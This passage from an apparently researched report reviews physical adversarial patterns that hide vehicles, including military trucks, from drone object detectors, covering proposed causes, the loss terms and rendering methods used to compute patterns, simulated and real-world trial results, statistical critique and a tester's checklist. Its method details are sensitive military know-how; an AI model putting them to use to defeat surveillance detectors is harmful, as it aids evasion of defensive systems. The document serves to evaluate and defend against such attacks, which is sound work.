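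Paint changes a truck's texture but not its shape, so a detector that relies on texture should be vulnerable to arbitrary stripes as well as computed patterns. The suggested remedy is to train the detector on images in which texture does not reliably identify the object. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on pictures redrawn in artificial styles, it learned to use shape. But a preference for texture does not explain why changes too faint to see can fool a network, so it can only supplement the other explanations.

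Two papers from 2025 examine whether adversarial patterns work because of how a network stores what it has learned. A layer has a limited number of dimensions, roughly the number of independent quantities it can hold, and networks seem to fit in more concepts than that by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sheet of paper, for example, has room for only two lines at right angles. To fit three concepts onto it, a network could point three arrows 120 degrees apart, but moving one unit towards any concept would then also move half a unit away from each of the other two. An opponent could use such an overlap to weaken "truck" by strengthening an unrelated concept.

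Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that superposition, the overlap of concepts within a network, is enough to create adversarial vulnerability. They offer it as a reason why one pattern can fool several models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may even be the main cause. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed resistance to attack, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that adversarial training changed superposition, which would also happen if the training affected resistance and superposition separately. If this explanation is right, reducing the overlap between concepts should make networks harder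 to fool.

The most recent proposal, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), argues that the set of images a network would call a truck extends in far more independent directions than the human idea of a truck does. A small change to almost any ordinary picture would then be enough to produce a wrong answer. The paper proposes reducing the number of these directions.

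The same paper also cites work from 2019 that found adversarial examples among pictures like those in the training data, which is evidence against the simpler idea that models fail only on unfamiliar pictures. Adding photographs of striped trucks to the training set may therefore teach the detector to handle unfamiliar paint but leave it vulnerable to computed patterns.

None of these explanations is generally accepted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* states that there is no consensus on the cause and no strong universal defence, and Gorton and Lewis also report no agreement on a mechanism. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it from toy models or handwritten digits. The research therefore does not support a supplier's claim to have removed the cause of adversarial examples, and a buyer should ask for test results.

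### What the program minimises

An attacker can compute an adversarial pattern without knowing why it works. During training, a program keeps the pictures fixed and makes small changes to the detector's weights that lower the loss, a formula that measures how far the program is from its goal. To compute a pattern, a program lowers a loss in the same way, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pattern's colours instead.

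Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patches against YOLOv3, an older relative of the detectors described earlier, which they had trained to find cars from above. They assumed white-box access. Their loss has three terms:

loss = highest objectness score + 0.01 × printability penalty + 2.5 × roughness penalty

Objectness is YOLOv3's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind. The loss uses the highest score in the picture because one high-scoring box is enough for the detector to report the car. Suppose three boxes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Halving the two lower scores would reduce the average from 0.6 to 0.45, but the detector would still report the car with a score of 0.9. The program always works to lower whichever score is currently highest, so it pushes all of them down in turn.

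The printability penalty rises when the patch contains colours that printers can't reproduce reliably. Without it, the program might depend on a vivid on-screen green that looks dull when printed. Woo and Lee did not vary the weight of this term, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

The roughness penalty, known as total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. A patch in a single colour scores zero, while random speckle scores high. In simulation, a patch computed without this penalty lowered the detector's objectness scores by an average of only 33%. The reduction was 81% with a penalty weight of 1.0, but only 47% with a weight of 40, because the patch was then nearly a single colour. One likely reason speckle did badly is that the simulation reduced every picture to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, which blends neighbouring dots. A distant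 camera would do the same, so effective patterns tend to consist of blotches. Other researchers add a term that makes the pattern look natural to people, which matters when a person is also watching.

Woo and Lee tried three layouts: a patch on the roof of the car, strips on the ground along three sides of it, and strips along two sides only. They pasted the patches digitally into pictures of a side street taken from a height of about 40 metres. As a control, they pasted in random patches of the same size. The detector's average precision on cars without patches was 56.2%.

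| Simulated patch | AP with random patch | AP with computed patch | Objectness reduction, random | Objectness reduction, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29% | 73% |
| Ground, three sides | 27.3% | 7.5% | 21% | 86% |
| Ground, two sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 16% | 67% |

A random roof patch, used as a control, lowered the detector's average precision by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed roof patch, so the computation cannot account for the whole drop. The patch covers a large part of the roof, which is much of what an overhead camera can record of a car. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed design rather than to the covering. Their objectness results support this, but their average precision results for the roof patch do not.

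The ground strips lower the detector's score for the car without altering the car itself. They can do this because detectors also use surroundings, such as the road, to recognize a car. The strips are practical only for parked vehicles, and they were less effective outdoors than the roof patch.

### Averaging over angles, distances and light

A pattern computed for a single photograph would probably stop working once the drone moved. Published methods therefore average the loss over many conditions, an approach called expectation over transformation. At each step, the program draws several random combinations of angle, distance and brightness, renders the picture a camera would take in each, and works out how the pattern should change. It combines these results into one small change, then repeats the process with new conditions.

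Woo and Lee rotated and resized their patches at random and varied the brightness and contrast. For some patches they also simulated weather, with fog, rain, snow, autumn colours and changes in light. In all six comparisons, the patches computed without weather lowered objectness more, but those computed with weather lowered average precision more. The roof patch, for example, lowered average precision to 4.1% when computed with weather and to 6.0% when computed without it. Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness results that simulating weather did not help. Neither measure is a miss rate, so it is still unclear whether an opponent gains anything from simulating it.

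An average can also conceal where a pattern fails. A pattern that hides a truck from nine directions out of ten has an excellent average, but a drone that circles the truck will probably still find it. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the results of three earlier methods by viewing angle and found that all three failed in similar places. They attribute this to the shape of the vehicle and to the parts that carry no pattern. Their own program records how hard each combination of angle, distance and light has been, and trains more often on the hard ones. This steers the pattern towards better worst-case performance.

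Defenders can also use the fact that failures cluster by angle. If many different patterns fail at the same angles, a second look from one of those angles is more likely to detect the target than one from a random direction. The clustering also means that testers should report misses separately for each range of angles.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, found two problems with the averaging. From a distance the car covers few pixels, so each step alters only scattered points of the pattern. To fill the gaps, their program copies each alteration to nearby points. Views from different sides can also conflict. A lighter door may work better from one side and a darker door from another, so the two changes cancel out. The program handles the hardest view first, then removes from each later alteration whatever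 repeats or opposes the earlier ones.

In simulation, YOLOv3 detected the ordinary car with an AP50 of 90.2%. Patterns computed by averaging without either repair lowered this to 11.8%. Copying to neighbours reduced it further to 3.5%, resolving conflicts to 8.6%, and the two together to 2.2%.

### From flat patches to whole vehicles

A patch on a vehicle's roof does not fool a camera that sees only the door. *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) mentions one group that mounted a screen on a car and changed the pattern to suit the camera's position, but this works only if the screen's operator knows where the camera is. A pattern that covers the whole vehicle does not require knowing the camera's position, but it is considerably harder to compute.

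To compute an adversarial pattern for a vehicle, the attack program needs a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. It stores the paint as a flat picture that wraps around the model. A renderer, the kind of program that draws scenes in a video game, then draws the painted model from any chosen angle. To improve the paint, the attack program needs to calculate how much each point of the flat picture affected each pixel of the drawing. Ordinary game software doesn't supply this information.

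The first groups to try this had to work around renderers that could not calculate how a change in the paint would change the image. Lou and colleagues recount that one group trained a network to imitate the renderer, and another developed patterns by trial and selection. Later groups used differentiable renderers, which calculate the effect of the paint on each pixel directly. Some methods still projected a repeated design onto the car from outside, which distorted it on curved panels. Methods that wrap the paint around the 3D model avoid this distortion and can cover every panel.

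TACO applies this approach to an American army truck, the M923. It puts the pattern on the body and the tarpaulin but leaves the wheels, bumper and exhaust unpainted, because crews don't usually paint those parts. A differentiable renderer first applies the paint, then a neural network adds realistic light and shadow taken from a picture of the same truck in plain grey. The network was trained beforehand to reproduce the output of the game engine Unreal Engine 5.

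The target was YOLOv8, which has no objectness score, so the loss lowers the scores of all 80 classes for any box that lies mostly on the truck. If it lowered only the truck score, the detector could still label the truck as another class, such as a bus. A second term reduces the overlap between the predicted boxes and the truck, and a third keeps the pattern smooth.

In the simulated scenes, YOLOv8 found the plain truck in 75% of pictures and the truck with the computed pattern in 1%. Camouflage designed for human eyes gave no protection here, as YOLOv8 found the truck with an ordinary military pattern in 82% of pictures. A texture of random pixels lowered the rate only to 68%, so nearly all of the computed pattern's effect in this test came from its specific design. But random pixels are a rather weak control because they blend into an even tone at a distance. Random blotches as large as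 those in the computed pattern would have been a fairer comparison.

The 1% figure also needs some caution. Dimitriu and colleagues set aside 8,000 pictures from new positions for testing, but write that they optimised the pattern on "the 8000 unseen samples". If these were the same pictures, the program fitted the pattern to the pictures used to test it. The pattern also made YOLOv8 report objects in empty parts of the scene around the truck, which matters for counting false alarms.

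### What recent renderers add

Errors in the renderer limit how well a pattern works on a real vehicle. If the simulated paint is too glossy or the shadows too soft, the pattern may rely on effects that don't exist outdoors. Lou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by building the three-dimensional model from photographs of the actual vehicle. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a large cloud of soft-edged blobs and adjusts the position, size, colour and opacity of each until the cloud reproduces the photographs. The cloud is quick to draw from new angles, and it is easy to calculate how each blob affects each pixel.

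In standard Gaussian splatting, the colour of a blob can change with the viewing direction, which is how the method captures reflections. An attack program can therefore give the same spot a different harmful colour for every direction, which no real paint could reproduce. To prevent this, R-PGA separates the colour of the surface from the light that falls on it and changes only the colour. It can then relight the vehicle for noon or dusk while the paint stays the same. A separate image-generating model adapts the background to the new light.

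Each of these additions lowered YOLOv3's AP50 in simulation. The score was 2.3% with all of them, 8.2% without the separation of paint from light, 6.8% without the adapted background, and 6.5% without the extra training on hard views.

The main results of the three full-surface methods are similar. This table gives AP50 in simulation, first for the ordinary vehicle and then for the patterned one.

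| Method | Detector used to compute the pattern | Other detector that kept the highest AP50 | Simulated camera distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, truck | YOLOv8: 73% to 1% | Faster R-CNN: 84% to 32% | 5 to 35 m |
| Liang and colleagues, car | YOLOv3: 90% to 2% | PVT: 90% to 28% | 10 m |
| R-PGA, car | YOLOv3: 53% to 2% | DINO: 90% to 74% | 5 to 20 m |

These distances are very short for military use. Liang and colleagues also tested at 5 to 15 metres with similar results, but none of the three groups placed the camera more than 35 metres away. At such ranges a vehicle fills much of the picture and every blotch of the pattern is sharp. When a truck spans only 7 or 20 pixels, as in the drone picture described at the start, far less of the pattern is visible. The detector also has less of the truck to recognise, so greater distance could help or hinder detection.

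The detectors sometimes missed ordinary vehicles too. In the R-PGA test, YOLOv3's AP50 for the plain car was only 53% over a range of views that included darkness, fog and a camera directly overhead. In the test by Liang and colleagues, it dropped from about 96% or more at low and moderate angles to 45% when the camera looked down at 60 degrees. Both tests used the detectors without retraining them, and the everyday photographs they had been trained on rarely show a car from above. At steep angles, then, the patterns were hiding vehicles that the detector already tended to miss.

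The pattern by Liang and colleagues was less effective at low angles, and AP50 rose to 12.5% when the camera was level with the car. They attribute this to the tyres, which carried no pattern and remained recognisable. The Russian painters also covered the wheels of their trucks, which removed this cue.

A method's apparent strength can also depend on the test conditions. Liang and colleagues reported that YOLOv3 had an AP50 of 2% against their pattern. When Lou and colleagues tested the same pattern over a wider range of angles and weather, the AP50 was 12% or 15% (two of their tables disagree). Their test was still a simulation, and they were comparing a rival method with their own.

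### The cost of practical limits and a better simulation

A more direct check on the simulations is to compute a pattern in one renderer and test it in another. *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) does this for overhead images in which a pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, so a car is about 36 pixels long. The researchers computed patterns against three detectors at once in a fairly simple differentiable renderer, then rendered the same vehicles in Blender, which simulates light more realistically but gives the attack program no feedback. They measured success as the net share of previously detected vehicles that the detector no longer found.

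With no practical limits on the pattern, the success rate was 95.8% in the renderer used for the computation and 70.0% in Blender. About a quarter of the effect disappeared without any printing, wind or dirt, merely because a second program drew the light differently. The researchers then added limits that a crew with ordinary materials would face:

| Pattern | Original renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
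| No limits | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Blocks about 15 cm wide | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Windows and similar parts left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks, clear windows and five fixed colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours, whole vehicle | 3.2% | 20.2% |

Making the pattern from coarse blocks weakened the attack only slightly, which hurts the defender because a crew could apply large squares with stickers or stencils. Leaving the windows clear weakened the attack much more.

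The two patterns with fixed colours did better in Blender than in the renderer used to compute them. The researchers had picked these colours from the backgrounds, so part of the effect may be ordinary background matching. Even random blocks in such colours hid a net 20% of the vehicles in Blender, nearly half as many as the practical computed pattern. The arbitrary control pattern should therefore match the computed one in both block size and colour.

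The same study also changed the shape of the vehicles. Bulges and dents without new paint had a 78.9% success rate in Blender, but only with large deformations that would make a real vehicle expensive to modify and awkward to drive. The result suggests that the improvised cages on military vehicles may affect a detector even if their builders intended them only for protection.

These detectors were also weaker than a buyer would expect. Trained on synthetic pictures, they reached an average precision of only 50 to 63% on real aerial photographs, while detectors trained on real pictures exceeded 80%.

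### Which detectors a pattern can fool

An opponent without access to the defender's detector has to compute a pattern against a substitute and hope that it also works on the real one. In simulation it often does, though less effectively. TACO's pattern, computed against YOLOv8, reduced AP50 to 5% for a version of YOLOv3 but only to 26% for DETR, which uses the transformer design. Patterns seem to transfer better to detectors that are related to the substitute.

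The results for newer and larger models are more encouraging for the defender. Lou and colleagues tried their YOLOv3 pattern on DINO and GLIP, which they call vision foundation models (large models trained on broad collections of data). GLIP's AP50 fell from 94% to 67% and DINO's from 90% to 74%. None of the nine patterns in the comparison lowered either model's score further. These results show only that a pattern computed against an old detector transfers poorly to these models. An opponent with a copy of DINO could compute a pattern against DINO itself, which the study did not test.

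Another reason for caution about transfer is that the detectors in the TACO tests, and the six main ones in the R-PGA tests, were all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Liang and colleagues also used detectors trained on it. These experiments therefore show that patterns transfer between network designs trained on the same pictures. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that the weakness comes from the training data, sharing the pictures should make transfer easier. A military detector trained on private drone footage might resist such patterns better, but it could have inherited weaknesses if its developers started from a model trained on COCO. A developer can check this cheaply in simulation by computing patterns against several public detectors and counting how many vehicles the military one then misses.

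## Testing adversarial patterns on real objects

Computed patterns can hide nearly every vehicle in a simulation, but tests on real objects have produced weaker and less consistent results. On the wrapped Peugeot described earlier, the pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 31 in simulation. Researchers call this loss of effect the digital-to-physical gap. Trials on real vehicles are expensive, so there are few. Small choices in how a team runs a trial can also make a pattern look much stronger or weaker than it is.

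### Wrapping a full-size car

Di and colleagues posted a preprint on the Peugeot trial in March 2026. They believe the trial is the first to measure how well a pattern covering a whole vehicle works on a real vehicle.

The pattern came from earlier work on a different car model, so the researchers matched the bonnet, roof, doors and boot of the two cars, rotated and resized the pattern for each part separately, and blended the seams. The design was only large enough for a 1:24 scale model, and they enlarged it with SwinIR, a neural network that fills in plausible fine detail. After checking that a printer could reproduce the colours, they printed it on matte film, because a glossy surface would reflect the sun and obscure the pattern. They left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered.

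The team pointed the car north, south, east and west in turn. For each direction, they photographed the car while walking around it at a near and a far distance, and also from a roof about two storeys up. This produced 394 daytime pictures, bare and wrapped car combined. They ran six ready-made detectors on the pictures at a confidence threshold of 0.25, without retraining them. The six included two older designs, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and the transformer-based RT-DETR.

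| Detector | Bare car missed | Wrapped car missed | Change in points | 95% range of the change, if 197 pictures of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.1 | +7.2 to +19.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.8 | +0.6 to +11.0 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | +3.0 | −1.7 to +7.6 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% | +2.5 | formula unreliable with a zero |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.4 | −8.1 to +5.3 |
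| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.2 | −9.6 to +3.2 |

The last column is a calculation from the published miss rates, explained below, and does not appear in the preprint.

The pattern had a clear effect on YOLOv5 and a smaller one on YOLOv8. For the other four detectors, little or no effect can be established from these pictures. These results are much weaker than the simulations suggested. But the trial was also fairly easy for the detectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from the pattern.

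### The gap between simulation and the real car

Di and colleagues also list results for the simulated car and a small model car. The table shows the share of cars missed, first without the pattern and then with it.

| Detector | Simulation | Model car | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% to 59.50% | 31.56% to 19.84% | 3.87% to 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% to 63.20% | 39.66% to 47.29% | 4.66% to 10.50% |
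| RT-DETR | 13.09% to 63.27% | 32.78% to 62.78% | 0.00% to 2.50% |

They estimate that the pattern was about 60% less effective on the street than in simulation against YOLOv5, the detector on which the real pattern worked best. By the same calculation, the loss was 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. YOLOv5's miss rate doubled in simulation but more than quadrupled on the real car, so a supplier could use these ratios to claim that the pattern worked better outdoors. A more useful measure is the share of cars the pattern hid from the detector, out of those it would otherwise have detected. For YOLOv5, this share was 43% in simulation and 14% on the real car. For YOLOv8, it was 48% and 6%.

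Di and colleagues attribute the gap to the stretching and cropping needed to fit the pattern to another car, to the enlargement, to printing and natural light, and to the robustness of detectors trained on large collections of photographs. All of these are plausible, but the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Di and colleagues don't report trying the adapted pattern on a simulated Peugeot, which would have been an easy way to find out how much moving it to another car had weakened it.

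The difficulty of the pictures probably matters too. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the plain cars in simulation but only 4% on the street, so the real pictures were much easier. In one street picture, the pattern lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, but the car was still detected because the threshold was 0.25. The same drop would have hidden a car that started at 0.35. A distant or half-hidden vehicle tends to start with a low score, so the Peugeot trial may understate how well the pattern could hide vehicles in typical military drone pictures.

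The tests on a model car also call for caution. Di and colleagues describe them as showing intermediate effectiveness, but YOLOv5 missed fewer model cars with the pattern than without it. Its precision on the same pictures fell from 97% to 45%, so more than half of its boxes were wrong. The pattern may have made the detector draw many more boxes, some of which happened to fit the car. A model car is also a poor substitute for a real one. Even without the pattern, the three detectors missed it in 32 to 40% of pictures, so a pattern that appears to work on a model may be hiding something the detector already had trouble recognising.

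### How much of the difference could be chance

Two batches of pictures of the same unchanged car would give slightly different miss rates by chance. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, a tester needs the number of pictures in each batch. Di and colleagues give only the total of 394, so the calculation here assumes 197 pictures of bare cars and 197 of wrapped ones. The true split must have been somewhat different, or some pictures must have contained more than one car, because 14 misses out of 197 cars would be 7.11% and 15 would be 7.61%, and neither matches the published 7.35%.

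The standard error measures how far the difference between two miss rates typically strays by chance. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ independent pictures, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For YOLO11 the standard error is √(0.0439 × 0.9561/197 + 0.0735 × 0.9265/197), or about 2.4 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the measured rise of 3.0 points is compatible with anything from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 7.6. The pattern may well have affected YOLO11, but this trial can't establish that it did.

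The falls for SSD and Faster R-CNN are also within sampling error, so the pattern need not have helped those detectors. The formula doesn't work for RT-DETR because one of the counts is zero. RT-DETR's 2.50% corresponds to about five missed pictures, all of the wrapped car. If the pattern had no effect, all five would be of the wrapped car about one time in 32, so the result is only suggestive.

These ranges are too narrow because the formula treats every picture as an independent test, while pictures taken from nearly the same spot tend to give the same result, as successive video frames do. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar pictures in a group and ρ is how strongly their results agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the pictures came in groups of ten and ρ were 0.3, the multiplier would be 3.7, and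 the 197 pictures would provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones. Both numbers are guesses, but not extreme ones. With them, the range for YOLOv5 would widen to between 2 and 24 points, and the range for YOLOv8 would now include zero.

A tester needs far more pictures to detect a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise like YOLO11's, from 4.4% to 7.4%, the tester would need about 1,000 independent pictures of each version of the car.

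The test used only one car and one wrap, and more pictures of them would not fix that. The result could be different on a van, or on a second Peugeot whose wrap had a few creases in other places, and nobody can calculate from these 394 pictures how different it would be.

### What changed besides the pattern

Di and colleagues took the wrapped pictures a week after the bare ones because they needed time to print and fit the film, so the sun, the background and the camera positions will all have differed somewhat. They mention this as one possible reason why two detectors missed fewer wrapped cars than bare ones. RT-DETR's strict average precision also rose, from 88.3% to 90.7%. If these differences made the car slightly easier to detect in the second set, the trial understates the pattern's effect on the YOLO detectors, and if they made it harder, the trial overstates the effect. Removing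 the film and photographing the bare car again would have given some idea of how much the differences mattered.

The trial included neither the arbitrary pattern mentioned earlier nor a car covered in single-colour film. Plain film would have covered the badges and changed the gloss just as the patterned film did, so testing it would have shown how many of the extra misses came from those changes alone.

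The evening pictures show that a missing baseline can be misleading. Di and colleagues took 200 more pictures of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, compared with 17.0% in daylight, and Faster R-CNN and SSD almost never missed it. They conclude that poor light weakens the pattern because the camera no longer records its fine detail, so the detectors rely on the outline, wheels and windows.

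That mechanism is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the pattern had simply stopped working, SSD's miss rate should have returned to about 14%, its rate for the bare car in daylight, but it dropped to zero. Something else must have made the car easier to detect in the evening pictures, perhaps the camera's distance or the background. The team took no evening pictures of the bare car, so there is no way to tell how the light affected the pattern.

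The 26 drone pictures are weaker evidence still, because Di and colleagues report only the wrong labels described earlier and no miss rates. Two of the four detectors that gave those labels, YOLOv9 and DETR, were not part of the main test. The team suggests that the pattern works especially well from above, where the camera records mostly patterned roof and none of the wheels. That may be right, and it would matter a great deal for drones, but it can't be confirmed without drone results for the bare Peugeot. Even if the team had reported a miss rate, 26 pictures would have given only a rough estimate. A rate of 50%, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 31 to 69%, assuming the pictures were independent.

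### Printed patches from above

An older trial, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), tested printed patches from overhead with a detector trained for that view. Du and colleagues filmed cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They presented the work at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision in 2022. The trial is now dated, since the detector was YOLOv3 and the patches covered only the roof or strips of ground beside the car.

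The researchers used photographs of each site and full access to the detector to compute a patch for that site, which they printed on coated paper. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. They compared the detector's average objectness score for the same car with and without the patch, rather than reporting a miss rate. The table converts their results into the share of the original score that remained with the patch.

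| Site and patch | Computed patch, simulation | Random patch, simulation | Computed patch, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 20 to 34% |
| Side street, ground strips | 19% | 78% | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, roof | 12% | 49% | 21%, 51% and 75% |

The roof patch in the side street showed hardly any digital-to-physical gap. It worked about as well printed as on screen, in both sun and shade, and on both moving and parked cars. The ground strips did better than the roof patch in simulation but worse than it outdoors.

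The car park results are harder to interpret. In simulation the roof patch worked better there than in the side street, but outdoors it worked worse on two of the three cars. Those two cars' scores fell to 51% and 75% of their original values, which is no better than a random patch had achieved in simulation. Du and colleagues did not print a random patch, so the computed design may have contributed nothing in these two cases. The third car, which was blue, fell to 21%, but it was the only one in the shade and its score was already lower before the patch was added.

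The detector still finds a car with a lowered score if the score stays above the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and an original score of 0.9, the detector misses the car if its score falls to 29% of the original (0.26), but still finds it at 75% (0.68). Du and colleagues also plotted how often the detector found each car at different thresholds, and a buyer should ask for that plot first.

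The 7,351 frames amount to just under five minutes of video at 25 frames per second, and the baseline for the side street comes from 21 seconds. Du and colleagues explain that aviation permits and staff availability limited what they could test.

Woo and Lee report eleven outdoor measurements alongside their simulations. All eleven values match those of Du and colleagues to the last digit, the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames are the same, and the table of results cites the older paper. The two papers therefore report the same outdoor trial, so Woo and Lee's measurements do not independently confirm the earlier ones. The papers' simulated results differ, but both sets rank the ground strips above the roof patch.

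Woo and Lee sensibly attribute the reversal to how precisely the strips must be placed relative to the car. A slightly different camera angle or a strip a few centimetres out of line can spoil the effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. Testers should be wary of simulated results for anything that has to be laid out precisely on the ground.

### The patches that failed in the desert

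A team from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They used a drone, flying mostly at 120 metres, to follow a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert and record 22 videos. They fixed printed patches up to 1.2 metres square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, and suggested that researchers may have overstated the real-world threat.

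Hartnett and colleagues photographed a patch up close with a phone, and the detector reported objects inside it that weren't there, so the printing had not destroyed the pattern. The detector reported no such objects in a picture of a blank wall. Patches pasted digitally into the desert pictures also worked. The failure therefore had to come from something between the printed sheet and the drone's camera.

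They suspect scale was the cause, and the patch sizes support this. One patch was 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite pictures in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres, so in the computation it was 48 metres across. The team printed it at 1.2 metres, a fortieth of that size. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its intended size removed the effect. They had varied the size during the computation for only one patch, and it did no better outdoors. Du and colleagues had matched the simulated patch to its printed size and varied it around that, which is probably a large part of why their patches worked.

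The desert patches might not have hidden the Jeep even with perfect printing. Hartnett and colleagues used a method that maximises the detector's overall error, and false boxes count towards that error as much as missed vehicles do. The most suitably trained detector had been trained on a military vehicle in a similar desert. In simulation, a large patch reduced its average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, but its average recall, which also counts boxes with low scores, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still drew a box around most of the vehicles, and its average precision fell mainly because it gave false boxes higher scores.

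The trial has other limits. The team searched the videos for visible effects but did not compare miss rates with and without a patch, so they could have overlooked a modest rise in missed detections. The detectors were also poorly suited to the scene. The one trained on satellite pictures reached an average precision of only 0.05 on its own test set and classified the Jeep as a haul truck. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they tested only a small part of the possible settings.

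The two overhead trials contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A patch of the right size, computed for one street, lowered the detector's scores for cars there. The patches that had no visible effect in the desert were the wrong size and had been computed from other people's satellite and aerial images. An opponent who knows the road and has the detector is in a similar position to Du and colleagues, while one who prints a pattern found on the internet is closer to the desert team.

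### Tests at military distances

The trials with printed patterns took place at fairly short range. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has worked with much longer distances, but it altered video digitally and did not print or paint patterns. For *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used existing videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres. They used the recordings up to 4,500 metres and added a faint computed pattern to the entire video frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

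The pattern worked well in this form. Van Lier and colleagues computed it from daytime infrared video of vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances. The average precision of a YOLOv3 detector fell from a mean of 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55. Shuffling the pattern's pixels, which kept their values but changed their arrangement, lowered it only to 0.46. These controls show that the arrangement caused most of the effect. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the individual values in the paper have a median of 90%.

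To use this attack, an opponent would have to break into the camera or the video stream. Paint on a tank, by contrast, blurs with distance. In a camera image 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a car 4.5 metres long spans about 150 pixels at 100 metres, and a painted block 15 centimetres wide covers 5. At 1,000 metres the car spans 15 pixels and the block only half a pixel, so neighbouring blocks merge into one colour. The TNO pattern avoids this because it can change every pixel of the frame at any distance. A zoom lens would bring back some of the painted detail, and an opponent could use larger blotches, but none of these studies tested either.

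Distance alone also makes vehicles hard to detect. At 4,500 metres, the detector's average precision was only 0.10 before the attack. Reducing it to zero counts as a 100% success in the results, even though the attack lowered it by only 0.10.

### Detectors the pattern's designer never had

A trial should include detectors that the pattern's designer did not use. The Peugeot trial used only such detectors, which may be another reason for its weak results. A designer can try to improve a pattern's transfer to other detectors by computing it against several at once, as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did in simulation.

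Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, did this with four detectors chosen for how differently they respond to changes in the pattern. They covered a 1:18 model car with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. Their measure of success is the share of pictures in which the detector's confidence was below 50%:

| Detectors tested | Simulation | Model car |
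|---|---|---|
| The four used to compute the pattern | 77% | 66% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82% | 73% |
| Other transformer detectors | 80% | 71% |

The pattern did at least as well against unfamiliar detectors as against the four it was fitted to, and it lost only about 10 points on the model car. These figures would be much more worrying than the Peugeot results if they held for a full-size vehicle, but there are reasons to doubt that they would. Liu and colleagues do not say how many pictures they took or how often the detectors scored the bare model below 50%. In Di and colleagues' tests, detectors missed the bare model car about a third of the time, even at a lower threshold. If something similar happened here, a good part of the 66 to 73% was not due to the pattern.

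Transfer can also vary widely between models with similar designs. *Vision transformers* (2025), a study by researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the Netherlands Defence Academy and other institutions, tested patch methods developed for convolutional networks on four transformer models that decide whether a picture contains a person. The attack success rates were 40%, 65%, 66% and almost 100%. The models with rates of 40% and 66% share the same basic design but differ in their earlier training. This was a classification task, so the percentages do not carry over to detectors. But the spread is a reason to doubt a supplier's claim that a system is safe because it uses transformers.

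In the TNO tests, by contrast, a pattern computed for the visible-light camera reduced average precision by only 7% on daytime infrared video and 2% at night. Each camera had a separately trained detector, so it isn't clear whether the change of camera or the change of detector made the pattern less effective.

### A checklist for a trial

A tester who wants to avoid these problems could plan a trial as follows.

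- Photograph the vehicle in at least four versions: its ordinary paint, plain film in the pattern's average colour, an arbitrary pattern with the same colours and block size, and the computed pattern. The plain film shows what repainting alone does, and the difference between the two patterns shows what the computation adds.
- Photograph all versions from the same marked positions and, if possible, on the same day. Two identical vehicles make this easier, because one can stay bare while the other changes. Photograph the bare vehicle again at the end.
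- Cover the full circle and several heights, including straight down if the system will fly, and report each range of angles separately.
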